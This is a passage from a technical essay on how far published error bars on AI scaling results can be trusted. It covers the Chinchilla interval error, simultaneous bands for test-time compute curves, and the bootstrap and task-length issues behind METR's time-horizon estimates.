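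The full version, which handles several inputs at once, extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of the rival formulas were simplified versions that can approximate the same curves if given enough breaks, but they extrapolated differently. In one test on ImageNet, the typical error in the logarithm of the error rate was 0.046 for the simplest version and 0.017 for the full one. The ability to fit any curve therefore doesn't ensure that a formula extrapolates well.

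Caballero and colleagues accurately extrapolated the parity curve past its break, but each point was an average over more than 100 training runs. They also simulated data without noise and found that even then, the formula could predict the curve beyond a break only if the fitted points lay close enough to it. With ten large models and one run of each, a break beyond the data may be undetectable.

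Ceilings cause a similar difficulty. The straight line for $p$ in the example reaches 100% at $10^{26}$ operations, so the true curve must flatten by then. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, can level off at both ends, but its ceiling may be below 100% if some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. When no model is near the ceiling, the data provide little information about its height.

Extra parameters make the band wider. For a formula with $k$ parameters, the argument for the straight line gives an approximate critical value of

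$$c=\sqrt{k\,F_{k,\,n-k}},$$

where $F_{k,\,n-k}$ is the 95% quantile of the $F$ distribution with those degrees of freedom. With ten models, this is 4.3 for a sigmoid with four parameters and 6.1 for the one-break formula with six. It is somewhat conservative for a curve in one variable, and for curved formulas it relies on a linear approximation that may be poor with so few models. The standard errors usually grow as well, especially outside the data.

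### The Chinchilla intervals

The best-known intervals for a scaling law were far too narrow. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best split of compute between model size and training data. They used the results to build a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted the formula

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

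where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Compute is roughly proportional to $ND$. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute $C$ gives a best model size proportional to $C^a$, with $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula to 240 of them. They estimated $a$ as 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval roughly 50 times as wide as the original. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require more than half a million training runs.

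The cause was a numerical mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. It also stopped too early in every bootstrap refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the bootstrap showed almost no uncertainty. One of the lead authors later confirmed this explanation. A bootstrap interval can therefore be very narrow because the fitting failed, so researchers should check that each refit has converged.

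The error also affected the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. The original fit implied about 70, while the corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The dispute was over the third method and its intervals, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found the main guidance robust.

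The corrected fit also shows why a table of parameters and standard errors isn't enough to draw a band. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate $B$ as 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and $\beta$ as 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. If these errors were independent, the term $B/D^\beta$ would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.2 at 100 billion tokens. But the errors largely cancel, because a larger $B$ with a larger $\beta$ fits the data almost as well. A reader needs the covariances or the bootstrap draws to get the right width. The original paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes this term by about 13%.

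The band also depends on the floor $E$. If $E$ is known and only one resource varies, $L-E$ follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the Working–Hotelling band applies to it. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with a 90% band around artificial data and state that the band is conditional on the floor and the power law. In practice the floor is uncertain. It was 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the corrected one, so a model with a loss of 1.95 is 0.26 above the first floor and 0.13 above the second.

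### What recent intervals cover

Many published intervals on scaling results aren't bands for the curve. Barseghyan and colleagues report 95% intervals for their formulas' average prediction error on higher-budget runs. They compute these intervals by resampling the runs while keeping the fitted formulas fixed, and state that the intervals leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the formulas. Each training run used a single seed. The resampling also treats the runs as independent, although runs with different budgets share their initial training.

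Refitting the formula to each bootstrap sample would account for fitting error but not for a wrong formula. Bryant and Liu explain that the resulting interval shrinks as the number of training runs grows, even if the formula is systematically off. The interval also leaves out the scatter of new runs around the curve.

One proposal uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a method's past errors. The procedure sorts the runs by compute, fits the formula to the 40% that used the least, and records its prediction errors on all the runs that used more. It then repeats this with increasingly large shares, up to 85%. The middle 90% of all these errors gives the interval for a new run.

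This is an improvement because the errors come from real extrapolations and include the effect of a wrong formula. But the guarantee requires the new error to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information, and a run far beyond the data violates this. The method also pools short and long extrapolations, so a forecast just beyond the largest model gets the same relative width as one at a hundred times that model's compute. The runs with the most compute contribute an error at every cut, so hundreds of errors may come from a few dozen runs. The interval also covers only one new run rather than the whole curve.

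Hu and colleagues train a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy during training. It predicts the rest of a training run from the first 20%, without assuming a formula. The band between its predicted 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of the outcomes. It contained 77.6% of them across the test runs, and 74.6% for a version of the network without access to the model's losses. This is good calibration for single outcomes, but we can't tell from it how often the band contained a whole run.

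The network's average error was 2.0 accuracy points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on models whose architectures, sizes and training data differed from those of the models used for fitting as on models similar to them. A band around a logistic curve that accounted only for sampling error would not have allowed for this increase.

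Zhang and colleagues plot benchmark scores against pre-training compute and draw curves that estimate the 98th percentile of scores at a given compute, so about 2% of models should lie above each curve. For example, they put this percentile at 54% on a hard mathematics benchmark for models pre-trained with $10^{24}$ operations. The curves are not upper confidence limits, so more data would make the estimates more precise without moving the curves towards the average model.

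Zhang and colleagues test the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin allows the share above the curve to be anywhere from zero to 4%, twice the intended rate. On the mathematics benchmark, too many newer models exceeded the curve in the earliest comparison. They checked only the range of compute that both periods shared, so the results are evidence about newer models within that range, not about larger ones.

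## Can accuracy against test-time compute carry a valid band?

Accuracy against test-time compute can carry a valid band, and it is the easiest of these curves to cover because a researcher can sample as many independent answers to a question as the budget allows. Measuring the variation in a training-compute curve the same way would mean training perhaps a hundred more models, which isn't feasible. The horizontal axis is usually the number $k$ of answers per question, so the band only has to cover the whole numbers from 1 to some maximum $K$. We don't need a formula for the curve or a limit on how sharply it bends, because we have data at every $k$.

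### Three curves from the same answers

In best-of-$k$ selection, a verifier scores the first $k$ answers, and the curve shows how often the top-scoring one is right. The verifier may be a reward model, a set of unit tests or the model's own log-probabilities. Pass@$k$ counts a question as solved if any of the first $k$ answers is right. Majority voting picks the most frequent of the $k$ answers. The table follows one question whose right answer is 12.

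| $k$ | Newest answer | Verifier's score | Best-of-$k$ | Pass@$k$ | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.4 | wrong | not solved | wrong |
| 2 | 12 | 0.7 | right | solved | tie |
| 3 | 12 | 0.5 | right | solved | right |
| 4 | 18 | 0.9 | wrong | solved | right |

Best-of-$k$ accuracy can fall as $k$ grows, because a new answer may be wrong and still get the highest score. Pass@$k$ never falls, and it equals the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve.

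If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its pass@$k$ on that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. Putting the observed share of right answers into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the coding benchmark HumanEval with the first unbiased estimator. With $c$ right answers among $n$, it is

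$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom nk,$$

the share of all sets of $k$ answers that include a right one. For 2 right answers out of 16 and $k=8$, this gives 0.77, while the simpler formula gives 0.66.

### From a distribution function to a curve

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) already gave valid bands for a similar curve, the tuning curve, which plots the best validation score found after trying $k$ settings of the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. If a researcher picks the settings at random, and $F(y)$ is the probability that one setting scores at most $y$, then all $k$ settings score at most $y$ with probability $F(y)^k$. Raising both limits of a band for $F$ to the $k$-th power therefore gives limits for the distribution of the best score, and these hold for every $k$ at once.

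The simplest band for $F$ comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the observed distribution function of $n$ independent scores is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true one everywhere. With 48 settings, as in one of Lourie and colleagues' examples, a 95% band extends 0.196 on each side. This is too wide at the top of the distribution, which matters most for a tuning curve. The lower limit for $F$ never exceeds 0.804, and $0.804^4$ is only 0.42. From four tries onwards, the upper limit for the median best score is therefore just the highest score possible.

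Lourie and colleagues use a band that is narrower at the extremes, based on the exact distribution of each ranked score. Its coverage exactly matches the stated level if scores vary continuously. In their simulations, bootstrap bands fell short of their stated coverage. One problem with the bootstrap is that no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed.

For a single question, pass@$k$ is the same calculation with scores of 0 and 1. An interval for $p$ gives a band for the whole curve. With 2 right answers out of 16, the exact 95% interval for $p$ runs from 0.016 to 0.383, so the band at pass@8 runs from 12% to 98%.

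This doesn't carry over to a benchmark's average, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@$k$ is 50% at every budget, but applying the formula to its average success rate gives 99.6% at $k=8$. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore computes such metrics for each task before averaging.

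Sarkar and Baichoo describe a way around this for pass@$k$, which is to draw a question at random from the benchmark, sample answers until one is right, and record how many answers were sampled. The distribution function of that number is the benchmark's pass@$k$ curve, so the inequality above covers the whole curve, however many budgets it includes. A 95% band with a half-width of 1/32, or 3.1 points, requires 1,889 such sequences of answers.

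### Best-of-k and the cost of brute force

Best-of-$k$ has no such shortcut, because the selected answer can change from right to wrong as $k$ grows. A researcher can still compute an exact binomial interval at each budget with a Bonferroni correction. For 64 budgets and 100 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a half-width of 1/32 takes 192,000 answers, or 30 paths (sequences of 64 answers) per question. An unbiased estimate of every point needs only one path per question, or 6,400 answers.

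Two features of the problem make a narrower band possible. The first is that different budgets share answers. Suppose best-of-$a$ is right on a question with probability $p$. A path of $2a$ answers can be split into two halves, and the winner of the whole path is the winner of one of them. If the two half-winners are both right or both wrong, going from $a$ to $2a$ answers does not change the outcome. One is right and the other wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then by symmetry the outcome changes half the time. The probability of a change is therefore $p(1-p)$.

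Sarkar and Baichoo's nested-winners lemma extends this to every budget $k$ between $a$ and $2a$:

$$P(\text{outcomes at }a\text{ and }k\text{ differ})\le p(1-p).$$

If best-of-16 is right 90% of the time on some question, going from 16 to 32 answers changes whether the selected answer is right at most 9% of the time. Results agree more often when the budgets are closer. For example, going from 60 to 64 answers changes the winner at most 6.25% of the time, whatever the verifier.

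Second, most of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between questions rather than noise within them. Sarkar and Baichoo measured this split on 185 held-out score pools, each combining one set of stored answers with one verifier's scores. At budget 64, about three quarters of the variance was between questions. When the aim is to estimate accuracy on a fixed list of questions, sampling every question equally often removes the between-question variance.

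Equal visits alone don't narrow a binomial interval, though, because its width depends only on the numbers of right and wrong outcomes. In their tests, adding equal visits to a binomial design changed the resources it needed by at most 3%.

### The paired audit

Sarkar and Baichoo's paired audit measures the within-question variance without first estimating the success rate. It samples two fresh paths for each question and compares their outcomes at each budget. If $A$ and $B$ are the two outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $p$ is their success rate, then $(A-B)^2$ averages exactly $2p(1-p)$, twice the within-question variance.

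The band rests on an inequality for such pairs. For any $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\mathrm E\exp\!\big\{\lambda(A+B-2p)-\psi(\lambda)(A-B)^2\big\}\le1,\qquad\psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda,$$

and the same holds with the sign of the first term reversed. Multiplying these exponentials over all questions and pairs gives a running product that starts at one and cannot grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The researcher can therefore check the band after every pair of rounds and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, without losing coverage.

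With $M$ questions, $J$ pairs of rounds, $D$ disagreements in total and a constant $\lambda$, the half-width at one budget is

$$\frac{\psi(\lambda)\,D+\log(2K/\alpha)}{2MJ\lambda}.$$

The factor $2K$ is a Bonferroni correction for the two sides of each of the $K$ intervals. In practice, the audit adjusts $\lambda$ based on the disagreement rate in earlier pairs.

Suppose accuracy is 80% on 100 questions, so the total variance is 0.16, and a quarter of that variance is within questions. Two paths then disagree on about eight questions per pair of rounds. With $K=64$ and $\lambda\approx0.44$, which suits that rate of disagreement, the half-width after $J$ pairs is roughly $0.013+0.090/J$. It falls below 1/32 after five pairs, or ten rounds, while the fixed design needs 30 rounds. The audit would also need about 30 rounds if all the variance were within questions.

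The audit further reduces the number of answers it needs by shortening the paths. Once the interval at a budget is narrow enough, the audit stops updating that interval, and later paths extend only to the largest budget whose interval is still too wide.

### What determines the cost

Sarkar and Baichoo prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed for a half-width of $\varepsilon$ in the worst case is

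$$\frac K\varepsilon+\min\!\big(M,\varepsilon^{-2}\big)+\frac{\Sigma}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term comes from the need to rule out rare answers that are wrong but score above all the others. If 0.15% of answers were like this, about 9% of paths of 64 answers would contain one, which could move the accuracy at budget 64 by more than the width of the band. The second term comes from the need to check enough questions to know their average. In the third term, $\Sigma$ adds up the within-question variance along the path, with each position $j$ contributing the largest average variance at any budget of $j$ or more.

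They fitted a practical version to audits of stored answers:

$$N\approx2.16\,KM+15.13\,\frac K\varepsilon+12.88\,\frac{\Sigma}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

These coefficients were fixed before any answers were generated for a new study of 100 MMLU-Pro questions with the model gpt-6-luna. The study's $\Sigma$, estimated from a separate set of answers, was 2.57. This makes the three terms about 13,800, 31,000 and 33,800, for a predicted total of 78,656 answers. The audit used 79,133 on average over three runs, which is 41% of the fixed design's 192,000. The prediction was within 0.6% partly by luck, since resampling the questions gives predictions from about 69,000 to 89,000.

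The paired audit also works for the other two curves, and took 62,267 answers for majority voting and 60,467 for pass@$k$. Another of the paper's audits needed 49,067 for pass@$k$. Stopping at the first right answer would probably have taken even fewer. The first answer was right 73.6% of the time, so a sequence needs at most 17.6 answers on average, and 1,889 sequences need at most about 33,000 in total.

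### Coverage in tests

The stored answers allow a strict test of coverage because the true curve is known exactly. Two Llama models had each answered questions from four benchmarks 100 times, and the audit draws from these answers with replacement. The paired audit had no misses in 3,255 runs, which covered the 185 held-out pools and 32 others that Sarkar and Baichoo had seen during development. At budgets up to 64, it typically needed 0.74 times as many answers as the competing method with a guarantee that used the fewest. For budgets up to 1,024, the ratio was 0.53.

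With no misses in that many runs, the average miss rate is almost certainly below 0.1%, although the method allows 5%. The bands are therefore wider than they need to be.

An ordinary bootstrap that resampled answers within each question missed the exact curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, against a nominal 5%. The excess is only about 1.8 standard errors, though Sarkar and Baichoo present it as a failure. The bootstrap band is much narrower. With the roughly 4,000 paths it used, the standard error in the 80% example is 0.3 points, so even a critical value of 3 would put the limits within 1 point of the estimate. I would use the bootstrap for a rough comparison with thousands of paths. The audit is better when there are few paths, or when someone wants to stop as soon as the band is narrow enough.

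The audit always starts with two complete rounds. At a half-width of 1/16, it needed more answers than the best competitor on all 185 pools, typically 40% more. At 1/64, it needed fewer on 179 of them.

### Choosing a budget from the band

A valid band narrows down which budgets could be the best and also bounds the accuracy lost by choosing a different one. If the lower limit at budget $k$ is at most $\tau$ below the band's highest upper limit, the accuracy at $k$ is within $\tau$ of the best. The budget with the highest lower limit always meets this condition with $\tau$ equal to the band's full width, which is 6.25 points for a half-width of 1/32.

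A reader can also subtract the price per answer from the middle of the band at each budget and pick the budget with the highest result. That budget's net value is within one full band width of the best possible.

These guarantees are often too coarse to show the differences that matter. Half of the 185 curves come within 3.1 points of their best value by budget 10, so a band with a half-width of 3.1 points rarely identifies one best budget. A half-width of 1 point in the MMLU-Pro study would take about 440,000 answers, according to the fitted formula. Those answers would cost only about $11 at the price Sarkar and Baichoo paid, but their answers were short and came from a cheap model.

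Large differences between curves are easier to establish. In the MMLU-Pro study, pass@$k$ rose from 73.6% to 96.0% over 64 budgets, but best-of-$k$ reached only 76.7% with the model's own log-probabilities as the verifier. At budget 64, the two 95% bands were at least 12.5 points apart. The probability that both bands hold is at least 90%, so the verifier was clearly failing to select correct answers that the model had produced.

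### New questions and larger budgets

The paired audit's low cost depends on a fixed list of questions. For a claim about a population, the variance between questions returns, and the worst-case cost grows like $K/\varepsilon^2$. Sarkar and Baichoo suggest auditing a random panel of $m$ questions and widening the band by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

For 100 questions, 64 budgets and $\alpha=0.05$, this band extends 19.8 percentage points above and below the measured accuracy. Reducing that margin to 3.1 points takes about 4,000 independently drawn questions.

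A band also gives little information about accuracy at budgets beyond its range. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) examines what best-of-$k$ accuracy at small budgets implies about larger ones. For one set of stored programs, exact averages at budgets 1 to 8 were compatible with an accuracy from 18.6% to 99.2% at budget 100. The actual value was 71.5%. The extremes are artificial cases, but they show that extrapolation needs further assumptions about how correct answers are distributed over the verifier's scores.

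### Error bars on published curves

Error bars on published test-time results cover different things. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) gives 95% intervals for accuracy on a fixed list of tasks and states that they exclude uncertainty about the choice of tasks. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) bases its standard errors for pass@$k$ on variation between questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate 95% interval at each $k$ but describes the result as the region where the true curve should lie, which requires a simultaneous band.

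The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plots success against tokens instead of the number of answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers and collaborators tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task and budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. Their main plot has a separate curve for each model, and its caption mentions no error bars.

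In two later plots, of repeated submissions and parallel attempts, the bands extend one standard error on each side of an average over models. These bands reflect how much the models differ, not how precisely their scores were measured. If six models had true scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, all known exactly, the band would still extend 7.6 points on each side. Even as an interval for the average of a larger population of models, a one-standard-error band computed from six models has only about 64% coverage at a single point.

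A valid band for one model is easy to construct on benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. Each attempt has a token count at which it first succeeds, if it ever does, and the accuracy curve is the distribution function of that count, so the inequality for distribution functions applies again. With one attempt at each of 100 randomly drawn tasks, a 95% band extends 13.6 points on each side at every token budget. With 12 tasks, the number McFadyen and colleagues used from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it extends 39 points. If the band only has to cover accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks, five attempts at each of 100 tasks give a band that extends about 8 points on each side at 20 budgets chosen in advance. These bands remain valid when an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, as long as separate attempts are independent.

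The curve's meaning also depends on how attempts are scored. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions is right, even when the model gets no feedback, so their curves resemble pass@$k$ more than the accuracy a user would get. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats the score at the largest budget as a lower bound on capability if the curve is still rising there. About 8% of tasks in its suite of short cybersecurity challenges needed at least 10 million tokens.

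Grading errors can also accumulate with more attempts, and bands based on sampling noise don't account for them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their automated grader accepts 0.05% of wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.26%. If these errors were independent, 100 wrong attempts at a question would produce at least one false success 4.9% of the time at the estimated rate, and 23% of the time at the upper limit.

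## What do the error bars on METR's time horizons cover?

The error bars on METR's time horizons cover uncertainty from the choice of test tasks, for one model at a time. They don't cover errors in the recorded task lengths or the possibility that METR fitted the wrong kind of curve. The plot of these time horizons against release dates, made by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, is probably the best-known chart of AI progress. People mostly use it to judge how fast AI is improving and whether progress is speeding up, which are questions about the whole trend.

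*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The model usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From attempts to a trend

METR gives each model about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, typically with six or eight attempts at each. It then fits a logistic function for the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

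$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, because the exponent is zero when $t=h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t_p=h\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies that $\beta$ is about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by about a third.

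METR's famous plot shows a second curve. METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, then fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### What the bootstrap resamples

The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. To get a model's error bar, METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It refits the logistic curve to each data set drawn this way, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Drawing families first accounts for the correlation between similar tasks. METR also weights each task in the fit by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

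The error bar therefore applies to a population of tasks rather than this particular list. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the quantity being estimated as the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%, averaged over all tasks of that length in the population.

More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow the error bars. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, going from six attempts per task to an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of its average success rate by only 4%.

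More tasks do help, particularly long ones. Claude Opus 4.5 shows this:

| Data and fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Larger suite, 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Larger suite, data file of October 2026 | 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |

The second row comes from METR's announcement of the larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, up from 14. The figures in the last row come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and date from after METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026.

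Thomas Kwa of METR stresses that the original interval should be taken at face value, and he does not know whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### One number for one model

Each error bar is a pointwise interval, which is wide enough for a reader who cares about one model's 50% horizon. This is true even though the horizon is where the success curve crosses 50%. At the true horizon, a 95% pointwise interval for the success rate contains 50% with 95% probability, so the task lengths whose intervals contain 50% form a valid 95% interval for the horizon.

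A reader who wants the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon and every horizon between them from one fit needs a simultaneous band. The logistic curve is a straight line when we plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, so the band for a straight line applies. With two parameters and a large sample, its critical value is 2.45 instead of the pointwise 1.96.

Error bars also need to be wider if they are to cover the true values for all models at once. Nguyen and Fithian analyse 26 models. If each model's 95% interval missed its true value independently of the others, all 26 intervals would cover their true values only about 26% of the time. The models attempt the same tasks, so their errors are positively correlated and the actual probability is higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

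The same correlation makes comparisons between models more precise than their separate error bars suggest. Suppose two models' horizons are each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors were independent, the ratio of the horizons would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7, but with a correlation of 0.8 the factor is about 1.5. Kwa describes the actual gain in precision as small and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

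### Running out of long tasks

The error bars grow very wide when a model succeeds on most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The upper limit of 66 hours comes from the logistic formula, since the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Without a formula, we can get an upper limit only by showing that the model succeeds less than half the time on the longest tasks. With one attempt at each of 19 independent tasks, an exact calculation could show this only if the model solved four or fewer. A band that assumed only that success falls with task length would have no upper limit on this model's horizon.

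When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

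Testing models on longer tasks may not clarify what a time horizon means. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month of work into pieces and share them out, so a month-long project may be more like several shorter tasks than one long one.

### How much the formula matters

In a March 2026 sensitivity study for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much the horizons depend on the analysis. The study concentrates on Opus 4.6, which was then the leading model and had the horizon closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

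When Barry replaced all of the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. The short failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so that it crosses 50% at longer tasks and 80% at shorter ones. Without them, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

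Barry then fitted about a dozen alternatives, including local linear, monotone spline and isotonic curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% horizon and about 2 at the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. In Barry's tests on held-out task families, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, but several other methods did about as well as METR's.

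Near the crossing point, a small difference in success rate between curves produces a large difference in horizon. With $\beta=0.6$, an error of 5 percentage points in the success rate near 50% moves the horizon by about 40%.

Barry concludes that estimates under reasonable choices generally stay inside the published intervals, which is true but not very reassuring when an interval spans a factor of 12. The intervals allow only for sampling error under one formula, so any error in the formula is additional. Barry estimates that alternative curves reduce the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. For Opus 4.6, a reduction of that size is about one standard error on the lower side of the interval and would cut the interval's coverage to about 83%.

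For some older models, fitting a different curve does move the estimate outside METR's 95% interval. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible monotone curve shared by all models. They found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model whose success rate crosses 50% in that range has a poorly determined horizon. Their estimates for six such models differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside the intervals. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve on all 12 of their measures.

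The disagreement about the 80% horizon is sharper. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate. But METR fits its curve to all the attempts at each length, so this variation already makes the fitted curve shallower. Under Barry's alternatives, the published 80% horizons look too low, if anything.

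### A few tasks can move the estimate

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. The success rate on one of these tasks rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

That pattern could mean the newer model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR it had not. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Critics had made a similar point about the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range in which the frontier was moving during 2025. METR doesn't dispute this, and Barry regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. The error bars do include this uncertainty, and the private-only estimate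 is well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### When the task lengths are wrong

METR's bootstrap treats the length of each task as known. For most tasks, METR sets the length to the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed the task. For 29% of tasks, it uses an expert's estimate. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that are at least 8 hours long. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4.

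These errors break a standard band because they are in the horizontal variable. Let $T$ be a task's true length, $W$ its recorded length and $m(T)$ the model's success rate at the true length. If the timing errors are unrelated to how well the model does, the data show

$$m^*(w)=\mathrm{E}\,[\,m(T)\mid W=w\,],$$

which averages the true curve over all tasks with the same recorded length. The effect is like smoothing with a bandwidth that the analyst can't narrow. Adding tasks shrinks the band around $m^*$, so a larger suite with the same timing errors can give a more confident wrong answer.

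For example, suppose a model solves every task with a true length below 4 hours and none above it. Its 50% and 80% horizons are both 4 hours. But suppose the recorded lengths have the error that Barry estimates for expert guesses, a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm. If true lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon stays at 4 hours but the 80% horizon appears to be 1 h 39 min.

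The 50% horizon is also biased near the end of the suite, where long tasks become rare. An unusually long recorded length is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. Suppose the true lengths follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1 hour, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 7.4 of the centre. With the same timing error as before, a true horizon of 8 hours would appear to be about 14 hours.

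To estimate the real bias, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 h 38 min. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. The bootstrap already captures some of the timing error, because mistimed tasks add to the scatter of results at each recorded length, but it can't capture the bias.

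### What the shading around the trend adds

METR's original plot also has a shaded region around the trend line, made by refitting the line to the bootstrapped horizons. The region pools information from many models, so it shows the trend's uncertainty better than any single bar does. But it is an interval for the line at each date, and a new model's horizon can easily fall outside it. It also assumes that the trend is a straight line and treats the set of models as fixed, since the bootstrap resamples tasks but not models.

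Making the shading simultaneous would be easy and widen it by only about 25%, since the trend has two parameters. Accounting for the dependence between models' errors matters more, because an unusually hard task suite lowers the whole line, just as a hard set of questions lowers a whole scaling curve. Barry describes METR's bootstrap as running separately for each model, which is fine for separate error bars, but shading built from separate draws would understate the uncertainty in the line's height.

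### The level

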